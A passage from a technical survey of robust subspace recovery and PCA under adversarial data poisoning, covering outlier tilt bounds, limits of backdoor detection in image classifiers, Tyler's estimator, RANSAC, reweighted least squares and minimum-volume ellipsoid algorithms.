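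If q is less than E, a perpendicular outlier has no effect, and the worst position is a slanted one. The outlier then lies in the plane of the weakest direction and a direction perpendicular to the subspace. If it makes an angle θ with the weakest direction, it turns that direction by an angle φ with

tan 2φ = q sin 2θ/(E + q cos 2θ).

This is largest when cos 2θ = −q/E, and the paper's formula for the maximum then simplifies to sin 2φ = q/E.

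| Outlier's squared length as a share of E | Worst position θ | Largest tilt φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.3° | 0.3° |
| 10% | 47.9° | 2.9° |
| 50% | 60° | 15° |
| 90% | 77° | 32° |
| Above 100% | 90° | 90° |

The same calculation works in two dimensions for clean points that do not lie on a line, if E is the difference between their sums of squares along the two principal axes. In the earlier example of 100 points with variances of 4 and 1, a planted point at height 10 turned the first component by only half a degree. A planted point at the same distance from the origin but about 55 degrees from the horizontal turns it by about 10 degrees. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) likewise finds that, when the data extend beyond the chosen subspace, the best rank-one attack depends on the attacker's budget and on the k-th and (k + 1)-th singular values.

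εn points planted in one place act like a single outlier with squared length εnR². With R = 1, a gap of 0.2 and ε = 1%, the formula gives a tilt of 1.4 degrees if the planted points replace points at the origin. If they instead replace clean points of length one on the opposite diagonal, the tilt doubles to 2.9 degrees, close to the bound of 3.2. The assumption-free angle bound is therefore nearly exact when ε is small compared with the gap.

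### Detection without assumptions

None of these bounds identifies the planted points. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can identify them without assumptions, because a backdoor can be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. They pasted hats onto cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on this data tended to label any image with an added hat as a cat, although every training label was correct. Triggers can also exist without an attack. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image can make a classifier trained on the unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball".

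The paper supports its claim with examples rather than a proof, but the reasoning is the same as for the two groups of points. Images of cats with hats may have been added by an attacker or taken by a photographer who likes them, and a detector given only the images must return the same answer in both cases. So no such detector can be right on every possible data set. How well one could do in practice depends on how often natural data contain features that look like a backdoor, which the argument does not settle.

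Khaddaj and colleagues then ask how strong a feature is instead of where it came from. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more example with that feature to the training set changes the model's output on examples that have it. They assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that occurs in equally many examples, and that a linear function of which examples are in the training set predicts the model's output well. If the margin is large compared with the prediction error, the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimisation problem.

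That problem is NP-hard and requires knowing the number of poisoned examples, so in practice they run a local search with many guesses at that number and remove the examples it selects most often. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the attacks had reduced accuracy on images with the trigger to between 11% and 76%. Removing the selected examples and retraining raised it to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one to three percentage points. Spectral Signatures raised accuracy on images with the trigger to above 80% in three of the eight tests, and SPECTRE did so in one of the six for which the paper gives results.

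The method required training 100,000 models for each test. In one test with 5% poison, the strength assumption failed at first because half of the training set contained so much poison that adding more made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this, but Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the failure by comparing their estimates with the true list of poisoned images, which a defender does not have. Another defence assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. It did slightly better in six tests, but restored accuracy to only 71% in one of the others. Each defence depends on an assumption that a different attack can violate.

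Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. The detector only has to decide whether a training set of N examples contains any poison. The examples are drawn independently, either all from the clean distribution or all from a mixture in which a share ε comes from the attacker's distribution. The detector is given the exact clean distribution, which is far more information than its mean and covariance. Clean and poisoned training sets are equally likely, so guessing gives an error rate of one half.

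The theorem states that if an example can take infinitely many values, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half, even if the attacker's distribution must be very different from the clean one. In the proof, the clean distribution is uniform over K possible values. The attacker secretly picks M of these at random and draws all the planted examples from that list. The two distributions are far apart, because the list covers only a small share of the K values. But if M is much larger than N², the planted examples almost never repeat, and without repeats the sample has the same distribution as a clean one. The error rate is at least

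½ exp(−N²/(M − N)),

which approaches one half as M grows. For images of the size used in CIFAR-10 and a list that covers 0.1% of the possible images, an error rate of 10% would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples.

Detection becomes possible when the data can take only a few values, because the defender can compare observed frequencies with the known ones. A second theorem in the paper covers an attacker who uses only values that never occur in clean data. If ε is 1% and the permitted error rate is 10%, about 2.6 million examples are enough for 10 possible values, but the theorem requires about 50 billion for 1,000 values.

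The impossibility theorem shows that a defender who knows the clean distribution completely still cannot detect every attack. But its proof uses an unusual case in which the clean images are uniform over all possible images, and so are pure noise, and the attack does not have to achieve anything. Each planted example is a random draw from the clean distribution, so it moves the principal components no more than an ordinary clean example would. The theorem therefore does not rule out a detector that finds every attack that can do damage.

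Pichler and colleagues also construct a harmful, undetected attack in a small example with two Gaussian classes and 150 training points. This result is weaker than the theorem but closer to what a defender faces. The detector projects the data onto a fixed direction and tests whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction poisons half of the points, reversing their labels and shifting them so that the projection keeps its distribution. The attack moves the classifier's decision boundary, and the test does not detect it (p = 0.24).

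## Subspace recovery from geometric conditions alone

Robust subspace recovery looks for a k-dimensional subspace that contains most of the points. Points in this subspace are called inliers, and the rest are outliers. In its basic form, the problem depends only on whether each point lies in the subspace, not on its distance from the origin. The theorems therefore require no mean, covariance or tail bound, but they also don't guarantee how much variance the subspace captures. They do require conditions on how the points are arranged, and most also assume that the inliers lie exactly in the subspace, which is rarely true of real data.

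### Looking for linear dependence

A set of vectors is linearly dependent if some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals zero. Any k + 1 points in a k-dimensional subspace are dependent. General position means that the data contain no other dependence, so a set of d points is dependent only if at least k + 1 of them are inliers. This holds with probability one if the inliers come from a continuous distribution on the subspace and the outliers from a continuous distribution on the whole space.

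The algorithm of Hardt and Moitra, published in 2013, has three steps:

1. Draw d points at random.
2. Check whether they are linearly dependent. If not, draw again.
3. If they are, find a combination that adds up to zero. Return the span of the points with nonzero coefficients.

The last step works because, in general position, the other points in the sample cannot cancel the part of an outlier that lies outside the subspace. Every outlier therefore has coefficient zero in the combination. Any k inliers are independent, so at least k + 1 of them must have nonzero coefficients, which is enough to span the subspace. *The Sharp Phase Transition of Tyler's M-Estimator for Robust Subspace Recovery* (Lerman and Zhang, 2026) adds that the data must contain at least d − k outliers. With fewer, the definition of general position does not restrict the outliers. *RANSAC Algorithms for Subspace Recovery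 and Subspace Clustering* (2017) notes that the algorithm does not need k as an input.

The expected number of inliers in a sample of d points is d times the inlier share. This number exceeds k when the inlier share exceeds k/d. For a 10-dimensional subspace in 100 dimensions, the threshold is 10%.

| Inlier share | Average number of inliers among 100 points | Chance of at least 11 | Average number of samples needed |
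|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 99.4% | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.1% | 87 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.0006% | about 180,000 |

The algorithm can find the subspace almost immediately when 80% of the points are outliers. A simpler method, which draws 10 points and works only if all are inliers, would succeed about once in ten million attempts. When the inlier share is below the threshold, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the dimension. At an inlier share of 5%, 87 samples are enough in the example, but with k = 100 and d = 1,000 the algorithm would need tens of billions.

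### What fast algorithms cannot do

The problem is NP-hard without conditions on the data, a result Gao and colleagues credit to Leonid Khachiyan. An algorithm that is both fast and correct on every data set is therefore unlikely to exist.

Hardt and Moitra also gave evidence that their threshold is the best possible. They showed that if the small-set expansion conjecture is true, finding the subspace is hard in the worst case when the inlier share is below k/d. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some small set of vertices has nearly all its edges inside the set from graphs where every set of that size has nearly all its edges leading out. Lerman and Zhang note that when k = d − 1, the subspace problem is NP-hard below the threshold even without the conjecture.

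These results limit how quickly the subspace can be computed, not whether the data determine it. Maunu and Lerman (2019) observe in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers* that if the inliers and outliers are both in general position, no k-dimensional subspace other than the true one contains more than k points, so k + 1 inliers determine the answer. For k = 10, eleven inliers among a million points in 100 dimensions would be enough in principle, but finding them by random sampling is infeasible.

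### Points planted on a line

An adversary need not place its points in general position. It can plant them on a single line through the origin, where any two are linearly dependent. If 1% of the data lie on such a line, a sample of 100 points contains at least two of them 26% of the time. The linear combination that equals zero can then include planted points, and the returned subspace can include the planted line. Maunu and Lerman describe a similar failure in a variant that draws only k + 1 points at a time. The variant can stop at a sample that contains just two planted points and return a corrupted subspace.

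Attackers may create this structure unintentionally, because representations of backdoor examples that share a mark often lie close to their own low-dimensional set.

If all the outliers lie on one line, the whole data set fits into k + 1 dimensions. According to Maunu and Lerman, k + 1 then replaces d as the effective ambient dimension, so the inlier share that fast algorithms require rises from k/d to k/(k + 1). In the example with k = 10, it rises from 10% to 91%, so the adversary's share must stay below 1/(k + 1), or 9.1%.

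This is the same limit as in the earlier example with equal groups of points on k + 1 perpendicular axes. Maunu and Lerman reject it as a general information-theoretic limit, because the limit depends on how the inliers are spread. The sought subspace contains more points than any other of its dimension if, for every direction in it, the inliers with a nonzero component along that direction outnumber the outliers.

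In the example with the axes, the smallest count is only 1/k of the inliers. If every set of k inliers is linearly independent, at most k − 1 inliers can be perpendicular to any given direction in the subspace, and the subspace is identifiable until nearly half of the data are outliers. At the other extreme, if one of the dimensions depends on a single inlier, an adversary can make a wrong subspace contain more points than the true one by planting two points on a new line.

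An adversary cannot destroy this kind of independence by deleting points, which is an advantage over the stability condition used for captured variance. If every set of k clean points is independent, so is every set of k surviving clean points. A defender who can justify the condition for the original data can therefore apply it to the remaining inliers.

### Tyler's estimator

Tyler's M-estimator, which dates from 1987, estimates the shape of a covariance matrix without using the lengths of the points. It starts with any positive definite matrix T and repeatedly replaces it with

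T_new = c × (the sum of xxᵀ/(xᵀT⁻¹x) over all points x),

where c makes the diagonal entries add up to one. The denominator is the squared length of x after whitening with T. Each step in effect whitens the data with the current estimate, rescales every point to length one, and computes the second-moment matrix. Moving a planted point farther out along the same line has no effect.

The threshold k/d comes from a short calculation. If the iteration settles at an invertible matrix, the points, once whitened and rescaled to unit length, have the same second moment, 1/d, in every direction. Their average squared projection onto any k-dimensional subspace is therefore k/d. The inliers still lie in a k-dimensional subspace after whitening, so each contributes a squared projection of 1 onto it, and in this case they can make up at most k/d of the data. When they make up more than that, the iteration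 cannot settle at an invertible matrix. Under suitable conditions, it instead approaches a matrix whose range is the inlier subspace.

Earlier work had proved this when the share of inliers exceeds k/d, assuming a form of general position. Lerman and Zhang extended the proof to a share of exactly k/d and weakened the general-position assumption. They require only that no other subspace of dimension below d contains as many points per dimension as the one being sought. Under this condition, the iteration converges to the right subspace from any starting matrix.

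Under the weaker condition, the 2026 theorem guarantees recovery with arbitrary outliers. Suppose any k inliers are linearly independent, there are more points than coordinates, and ε is below 1/(k + 1). A planted line contains at most εn points per dimension, fewer than the (1 − ε)n/k in the clean subspace. Any subspace that contains the clean one and some outliers has at least k + 1 dimensions, so it has at most n/(k + 1) points per dimension, which is also fewer. The remaining subspaces contain at most k − 1 inliers and likewise have fewer points per dimension than the clean subspace. *RANSAC Revisited* calls the estimator ineffective against adversarial contamination because the earlier proof assumed general position, but the 2026 theorem shows that this is too pessimistic for noiseless data and small ε.

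At larger ε, the same theorem can guarantee convergence to a subspace the attacker chose. Suppose the outliers are spread generically over a j-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the clean one. Once ε exceeds j/(j + k), the planted subspace has more points per dimension than the clean one, and the iteration converges to it instead. The table gives these thresholds for k = 10 and d = 100.

| Dimension of the planted subspace | Corrupted fraction at which the estimator switches |
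|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 90% |

An attacker therefore gains by concentrating the planted points in as few dimensions as possible. The last row matches the threshold for general position, an inlier share of 10%.

The estimator also works on the earlier example with 10,000 rows, of which 100 are copies of one forged vector. The clean subspace contains 9,900 points in five dimensions, or 1,980 per dimension, compared with 100 on the forged line. If all 32 sign patterns are equally common among the original clean rows, no other subspace has nearly as many points per dimension, so the estimator recovers the clean subspace. It continues to do so until about 16.7% of the rows are forged, whereas the theorem for Outlier Pursuit stops applying at about 1.5%.

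These results require noiseless inliers. If every point has a little continuous noise, no k-dimensional subspace contains more than k points, and the theorem's condition fails. The estimated matrix may still have k eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest, but *RANSAC Revisited* describes the existing theory for that case as limited.

### Distances instead of squared distances

PCA minimises the sum of squared distances to a subspace. Minimising the sum of unsquared distances instead gives distant outliers less influence. Suppose 99 points lie at 2 or −2 on the horizontal axis and an attacker adds one point on the vertical axis. PCA switches to the vertical axis when the added point is about 20 from the origin, but the line with the smallest total distance stays horizontal until the point is 198 away. An attacker who can move the point farther than that can still change the fitted line.

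The usual algorithm for this criterion is iteratively reweighted least squares. Each round runs PCA with every point weighted by one over its distance to the current subspace, so distant points have less influence. A point exactly on the subspace would get infinite weight, so the algorithm replaces very small distances with a minimum value.

In *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery*, Lerman, Li and colleagues (2025) set this minimum at a chosen quantile of the current distances and never let it increase. They prove, for the first time for this method, that the algorithm reaches the inlier subspace from any starting point. They also prove that the excess total distance shrinks at least geometrically.

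The conditions are more demanding than those for Tyler's estimator:

- No competing subspace may contain too large a share of the points.
- The inliers must extend in every direction of their subspace, by an amount that outweighs the alignment of the outliers by a factor of order √k.
- Even a fixed part of the inliers must have a larger sum of squares in its weakest direction than all the outliers have in their strongest.

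The last condition again depends on second moments, so a single distant outlier can violate it. Lerman and colleagues therefore restrict adversarial outliers to the unit sphere. If the inliers are Gaussian, of comparable length, and more than 80% of the data, the conditions hold when there are at least a constant times k inliers per outlier, which again limits the adversary's share to order 1/k.

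If the outliers are Gaussian in all directions and similar in scale to the inliers, a ratio of order k/d is enough when k is much smaller than d. The proof for that case requires order d³ log d points, or about 4.6 million in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. It also sets the quantile to half the true inlier share, which a defender would have to guess. Lerman and colleagues report that the algorithm tolerates noise in practice, but they leave a proof of this to future work.

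### Voting for a subspace

Random sample consensus (RANSAC), a method from the 1980s, draws points until they span k dimensions, then counts how many points in the whole data set lie close to that span. It repeats this until it finds a subspace with more than half of the points near it. Maunu and Lerman show that this version withstands outliers planted along a line. If any k inliers are linearly independent, a wrong subspace that contains the line has at most k − 1 inliers, so it can't contain more than half of the points unless the outliers make up nearly half of the data.

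The drawback of RANSAC is its running time. A draw succeeds if all k points are inliers, which takes about (1/(1 − ε))ᵏ attempts on average. At ε = 30%, this is 35 attempts for k = 10 but 1.6 million for k = 40. At ε = 1/(k + 1), the average is below 2.8 for every k. RANSAC is therefore fast over the same range of ε in which Tyler's estimator withstands every placement of the outliers. Beyond that range, RANSAC can still succeed if k is small.

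*RANSAC Revisited* compares the methods on 500 points in 100 dimensions. The clean points are Gaussian in a 10-dimensional subspace, and the planted points are Gaussian in a perpendicular plane, with ten times the variance. Tyler's estimator, reweighted least squares and the Hardt–Moitra algorithm all failed as ε increased, while RANSAC was more stable. Based on the number of points per dimension, Tyler's estimator should switch to the planted plane when ε reaches about 16.7%.

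RANSAC failed, however, when the user set k just one too high. The extra dimension lets the subspace pass through any planted point while keeping every inlier's vote, so the votes no longer exclude the attacker's direction. Gaussian noise also reduced RANSAC's accuracy considerably. Raising k from 10 to 40 at ε = 20% made it about 1,000 times slower, close to the factor of 800 that the formula for the number of attempts predicts.

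The paper's own method, RANSAC+, addresses these problems in two stages. The first stage draws batches of 2, 4, 8 and more points until at least half of the remaining points lie close to the span of a batch. This span nearly contains the clean subspace, and its dimension is at most a constant multiple of k, which never exceeded 1.91 in the simulations. The second stage projects all the data onto this span and draws many new batches. A batch without outliers has only k singular values above the noise level, so the smallest (k + 1)-th singular value across all batches reveals both k and the subspace. This stage takes time of order k³eᵏ, which does not depend on n or d but is still exponential in k.

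The theorem covers strong contamination with additional Gaussian noise, for ε up to 10%. It assumes the clean data satisfy a small-ball condition, meaning that along every direction in the subspace, a clean point lies at least a fixed number of standard deviations from zero with probability at least 3/4. Unlike a tail bound, this condition limits how many points lie near the centre, so it allows heavy tails but excludes any direction in which only a rare group of clean points varies. The defender must also supply the noise level and, for the second stage, ε.

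The proof applies only when the noise is very small. For Gaussian clean data with k = 10 and d = 100, its constants require the noise in each coordinate to have a standard deviation below about 1/4,000 of the smallest clean standard deviation within the subspace. The algorithm may well tolerate more noise, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Other methods also trade noise tolerance against assumptions. The noisy version of the Hardt–Moitra algorithm needs a condition on determinants that *RANSAC Revisited* describes as unrealistic under adversarial contamination. Gao and colleagues describe a later method that tolerates a small amount of noise, which shrinks as a power of n, when random perturbations keep the data from being worst-case. They also cite methods that tolerate more noise but assume, for example, Gaussian inliers. Their own algorithm drops these assumptions but returns a larger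 subspace.

### A prediction of hardness that failed

Researchers often judge whether a statistical problem has a fast algorithm by the low-degree method. The task is to tell a data set with hidden structure, from a distribution P, from one without it, from a distribution Q. The method considers polynomials f of the data up to some degree and computes the largest possible value of

|E_P f − E_Q f| / √(Var_Q f),

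the difference between the two averages of f relative to its standard deviation under Q. If this ratio stays bounded even for fairly high degrees, the low-degree conjecture predicts that no fast algorithm that tolerates noise can solve the problem.

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a simple case in which this prediction is wrong. Under Q, the points have random directions and widely varying lengths, and no lower-dimensional subspace has positive probability. Under P, a small share of the points lies exactly at the origin, which is a subspace of dimension zero. The rest are distributed so that polynomials can barely distinguish P from Q.

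One version in 10,000 dimensions uses a sample of about 920 points. About nine of them (1%) are at the origin under P and none are under Q, so an algorithm only has to count them. Yet the ratio stays bounded up to a degree that grows almost as fast as the square root of the dimension. In a related construction, the hidden points lie on a line, and the averages of all polynomials of sufficiently low degree agree exactly. A fast algorithm still solves the problem by looking for points that are nearly linearly dependent.

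Previously known exceptions to the low-degree method were mostly algebraic algorithms that fail with a little noise. The algorithms here still work after an adversary moves every point slightly, or after some of the points from P are replaced with draws from Q. Jia and Vijayaraghavan attribute the low-degree method's failure to anti-concentration, the property that a well-spread distribution puts few points in any very small region. The algorithms use this property, but low-degree polynomials do not capture it well. An earlier counterexample by Buhai and co-authors relied on error-correcting codes.

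Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that the statistical query model, which lets an algorithm see only estimated averages over the data, also gives wrong predictions for their problem. The evidence that fast robust covariance estimation needs about d² points also comes from a restricted model of computation. The new result shows that an algorithm outside such a model can succeed on a closely related problem, though it doesn't refute that evidence. The k/d threshold for subspace recovery rests instead on the small-set expansion conjecture, and the new example is consistent with that threshold. For a line in 10,000 dimensions, the threshold is an inlier share of 0.01%, so a hidden line containing 1% of the points is well within the range where the Hardt–Moitra algorithm is fast.

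## Worst-case subspace recovery with no conditions on the data

Exact subspace recovery needs some condition on the points. Lerman and Zhang consider their condition about as weak as possible, because nothing in the data distinguishes two subspaces that hold equally many points per dimension. An algorithm for arbitrary data therefore needs a more modest goal. Gao and colleagues look for a subspace that passes near most of the points, allowing it to have more dimensions and miss more points than the best subspace. They describe their result as the first polynomial-time guarantee for the worst case.

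### The smallest ellipsoid around most of the points

The algorithm first looks for a small ellipsoid. An ellipsoid with centre c is the set of points x with (x − c)ᵀM⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1, where M is a positive definite matrix. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of M, and half the length of each axis is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. Its volume is proportional to the product of these half-lengths, which equals √det M.

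In 1985 Peter Rousseeuw proposed describing the centre and shape of a data set by the ellipsoid of least volume that covers h of the n points. *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*, by Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, explains that the estimator is affine equivariant, meaning that a change of units, or any other invertible linear map, transforms the ellipsoid in the same way as the data. Davies (1992), in *The Asymptotics of Rousseeuw's Minimum Volume Ellipsoid Estimator*, notes that no affine equivariant estimator withstands a larger share of outliers. But the estimator's error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many points, compared with four times for an average.

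Finding this ellipsoid exactly is NP-hard, and so is approximating its volume within any fixed factor. If most of the points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, an ellipsoid around them can have volume zero. Every multiple of zero is zero, so an approximation algorithm would have to detect this case, and it would then solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether such a subspace exists.

Gao and colleagues therefore compare their ellipsoid only with those that are not too flat. The condition number β of an ellipsoid is the ratio of its longest axis to its shortest, so a ball has β = 1 and a completely flat ellipsoid has infinite β. Suppose that some ellipsoid E* with condition number at most β contains a share 1 − ε of the points. For any γ between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds an ellipsoid that contains a share 1 − O(ε/γ) of the points and whose volume is at most

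(4β)^(2γ(d+1)) times the volume of E*.

With β = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, this factor is equivalent to making every axis about 18% longer. A ball around E* could have a radius 1,000 times the shortest half-axis. However, the algorithm may leave out a fraction of the points equal to a constant times 100ε, so such a small γ makes sense only if ε is far below 1%. The user does not need to know β, because the algorithm does not use it and the bound holds for every β at once.

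### Removing points by their weight

The smallest ellipsoid around all the points is easy to compute. If the centre is the origin, it is the solution of a convex program over positive definite matrices Q = M⁻¹:

maximise log det Q subject to aᵢᵀQaᵢ ≤ 1 for every point aᵢ.

The program has a dual, a companion problem that assigns a weight to each point:

maximise log det (w₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + wₙaₙaₙᵀ) subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = d.

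At the optimum, the weighted matrix in the dual equals M. Only points on the surface of the ellipsoid have positive weight, and no weight needs to exceed 1. The weights thus show which points prevent the ellipsoid from being smaller.

The two-dimensional example from the first section, with 99 clean points at (±2, ±1) and one planted point on the vertical axis, illustrates this. When the planted point is at height 20, the smallest ellipse centered at the origin that contains all the points has half-axes of 2.0 and 20. The planted point has weight 0.997, and the 99 clean points have a combined weight of 1.003. Without the planted point, the half-axes are 2.8 and 1.4, and the area is a tenth as large. At height 10, where the planted point had almost no effect on ordinary PCA, its weight is already 0.99.

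The algorithm uses the weights as removal probabilities:

1. For each pair of points, take the ball centred at the first point that just reaches the second, and set aside all points outside it.
2. Solve the dual for the points that are left, and remove each one with probability equal to its weight.
3. Repeat step 2 a constant times εn/(γd) times, then compute the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points.
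4. Run the whole procedure O(log n) times. Return the smallest ellipsoid found that contains enough of the original points.

At least one of the balls contains every point of E* and has a radius at most twice the longest half-axis of E*. The other balls cannot make the output worse, because the algorithm keeps only the best result.

The number of rounds comes from a counting argument like the one for HR-PCA. Here, an outlier is any point outside E*. The weights add up to d, so a round removes about d points on average. As long as the outliers have at least γd of the weight, they are at least a fraction γ of the removed points. There are only εn outliers, so this can last for only about εn/(γd) rounds. In those rounds the algorithm removes about εn/γ points, which is why the theorem has the factor ε/γ.

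It remains to show that the ellipsoid is small once the outliers hold less than γd of the weight. Let S be the matrix of E*. Gao and colleagues use a geometric form of the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which in this setting gives

log det M − log det S ≤ w₁ log(a₁ᵀS⁻¹a₁) + … + wₙ log(aₙᵀS⁻¹aₙ).

A point inside E* has aᵢᵀS⁻¹aᵢ ≤ 1, so its term is zero or negative. For an outlier, the ball from step 1 limits aᵢᵀS⁻¹aᵢ to 16β². The right side is therefore at most γd log(16β²), or γ(d + 1) log(16β²) when the centre is unknown. Since the volume is proportional to √det M, the volume ratio is at most (4β)^(γ(d+1)), the square root of the factor in the theorem.

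The inequality holds only for optimal weights. Suppose half of the axes of E* are long and half are short, and the outliers lie far out along all the short axes. Even a small weight on the outliers, spread over all those directions, would make the ellipsoid much larger. But such weights would not be optimal, because moving about half of the total weight to the outliers would increase the determinant further. The optimal weights therefore put enough weight on the outliers that they can be removed.

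These steps assume nothing about the clean points except that they lie in E*. The running time is polynomial but very high, because Step 1 alone produces 10⁸ balls for 10,000 points, and each ball requires solving at least one convex program. If all points have length one, as in subspace recovery, a single ball is enough.

### From a thin ellipsoid to a subspace

Points near a subspace fit in an ellipsoid that is long within the subspace and thin in the other directions. To find the subspace, Gao and colleagues scale every point to length one, run the ellipsoid algorithm, and return the span of the axes whose half-length is at least τ. Every point in the ellipsoid lies within τ of this span because the remaining axes have half-lengths less than τ.

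Bounding the ellipsoid's volume also bounds the dimension of the span, since too many long axes would make the volume too large. But a few extremely short axes could keep the volume tiny however many long axes there were, so the algorithm first adds a little Gaussian noise to every point. No direction then has most of the points almost exactly at zero, so no axis can be much shorter than the noise.

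The resulting theorem applies when a fraction 1 − ε of the points lie within τ^(4/γ) of some subspace of dimension (1 − 8γ)d. With high probability, the algorithm then returns a subspace of dimension at most (1 − γ)d that lies within τ of a fraction 1 − O(ε/γ) of the points. Distances are relative to each point's length. ε must count both the points the adversary replaced and any clean points that were far from the subspace.

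The formal version of the theorem also requires the number of points to be at least a constant times d log(d/τ^(4/γ)), plus γd/ε, although a defender with too few points can duplicate the data. The proof also requires τ to be sufficiently small. The theorem bounds the final distance by τ, but the proof gives τ plus a multiple of the added noise, for a total of at most 2τ.

For d = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the theorem works out as follows:

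- The hidden subspace has 200 dimensions, and the returned one has up to 900.
- The share of points left out is about ten times ε, multiplied by a constant that the paper does not specify.
- The points near the hidden subspace must lie within 10⁻⁴⁰ of it.
- With ε = 1%, the data must contain about 109,000 points if the constant in the sample size is one.

In 1,000 dimensions, a typical unit vector lies about 0.32 from a random 900-dimensional subspace, so a distance of 0.1 for most of the points is informative even for a subspace this large. The returned subspace can still contain every planted point, so it does not identify which points to remove. The theorem also does not bound the captured variance.

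### What noise does to the guarantee

The required closeness of 10⁻⁴⁰ is far below the rounding error of double-precision numbers, which is about 10⁻¹⁶. Taken literally, the theorem applies only to points that lie exactly in a subspace. The theorem is strong for such points because the defender can make τ arbitrarily small without leaving out more points.

Most of this strictness comes from loose rounding in the proof. Suppose the clean points lie within 0.0005 of the hidden subspace and the algorithm adds noise of the same size. The ellipsoid theorem then limits the ellipsoid's volume to about 10⁻¹⁵²⁸ times that of the unit ball. If 900 half-axes were at least 0.1 long, the ratio would be at least 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, above this limit, because the added noise makes the other 100 at least about 10⁻⁶ long. The returned subspace therefore has fewer than 900 dimensions, as in the theorem, even though the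 points can be much farther than 10⁻⁴⁰ from the hidden subspace.

But ordinary PCA also has a guarantee of this kind for points of length one. The average squared distance of all the points from the hidden 200-dimensional subspace is at most about ε, because only a share ε lies far away and no distance exceeds 1. Adding the best 700 of the other 800 directions to the subspace reduces this average to at most ε/8. PCA with 900 components does at least as well, so at most a share ε/(8τ²) of the points lie farther than τ from its subspace.

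The table compares the two methods for ε = 0.1%, d = 1,000 and γ = 0.1. C is the unspecified constant in the ellipsoid theorem.

| Tolerance τ | Closeness in the theorem | Closeness by direct calculation | Left out, ellipsoid method | Left out, PCA with 900 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.004 | C × 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.0005 | C × 1% | 1.25% |
| 0.03 | 10⁻⁶¹ | 0.00006 | C × 1% | 14% |
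| 0.01 | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.000009 | C × 1% | No guarantee |

The ellipsoid method has a clear advantage only at small tolerances, and at those tolerances it needs points that are almost exactly in the subspace. Representations from a trained network are unlikely to be that close. For the CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier, 200-dimensional subspaces kept a little over 99% of the signal, so the typical relative distance from the subspace was nearly 0.1.

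PCA tolerates noise of that size. If the clean points lie within 0.1 of a 200-dimensional subspace and ε is 1%, the same argument shows that at most 2.8% of the points lie farther than 0.3 from the subspace found by PCA with 900 components. For noisy representations, the ellipsoid theorem currently adds little to what PCA on normalised data guarantees.

A smaller γ makes the noise problem worse. At γ = 0.01, the hidden subspace can have 920 dimensions and the returned one at most 990. A tolerance of 0.1 then requires a closeness of about 10⁻²⁴, by the same direct calculation.

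### Why the ellipsoid must be larger

Gao and colleagues also prove that some loss in volume is unavoidable for polynomial-time algorithms if the small-set expansion conjecture is true. For suitable constants ε and δ, and any γ below δ, no such algorithm can then distinguish two kinds of data. In the first, an ellipsoid with condition number β and volume K covers a 1 − ε fraction of the points. In the second, every ellipsoid that covers a 1 − (1 + δ/2)ε fraction of the points has volume at least β^(γd/2) K.

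The proof turns a graph with d vertices into points with d coordinates. An edge between vertices i and j becomes a unit vector whose coordinates i and j are both 1/√2. The vectors for all edges within a set of s vertices lie in an s-dimensional subspace. Conversely, if a set of edges touches s vertices in total, its vectors span at least s/2 dimensions. A low-dimensional subspace that contains many of the points therefore corresponds to a small set of vertices with many edges inside it, and such a set is hard to detect if the conjecture holds.

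The lower bound and the algorithm's guarantee both raise β to a power proportional to d, but they allow very different numbers of missed points. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound applies to algorithms that miss at most 2.5% more points than necessary, whereas the algorithm may miss O(1/γ) times as many as necessary. A much better algorithm could exist between these limits.

### Related work from 2026

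*Differentially Private Approximation of the John Ellipsoid* (Mahpud, Sheffet and Omer, 2026) gives a faster way to compute a similar ellipsoid. The algorithm may leave out a fraction κ of the points. It starts with equal weights and repeatedly multiplies the weight of each point aᵢ by aᵢᵀM⁻¹aᵢ, where M is the current weighted second-moment matrix. Before computing M, it caps every weight at d/(κn) to limit the influence of any single point. It runs for about log(1/κ)/γ rounds, where γ is now the permitted error in each direction. With κ = 1% and γ = 0.1, it takes 47 rounds, each with only one matrix computation and no convex solver.

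However, the volume guarantee is relative to the smallest ellipsoid around all the points, including the planted ones. In the two-dimensional example, this benchmark would be the ellipse with half-axes of 2.0 and 20, ten times as large as the one around the clean points. The guarantee therefore does not imply that the algorithm has removed the attacker's influence, and it cannot replace Gao and colleagues' theorem in subspace recovery.

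Mahpud and colleagues also give a differentially private version, whose output distribution barely changes when one point is changed. It adds noise to M in every round. The accuracy guarantee requires that, in every direction, only a small share of the points have coordinates near zero. Data close to a low-dimensional subspace violate this condition, because nearly all the points have coordinates close to zero in any direction perpendicular to the subspace.

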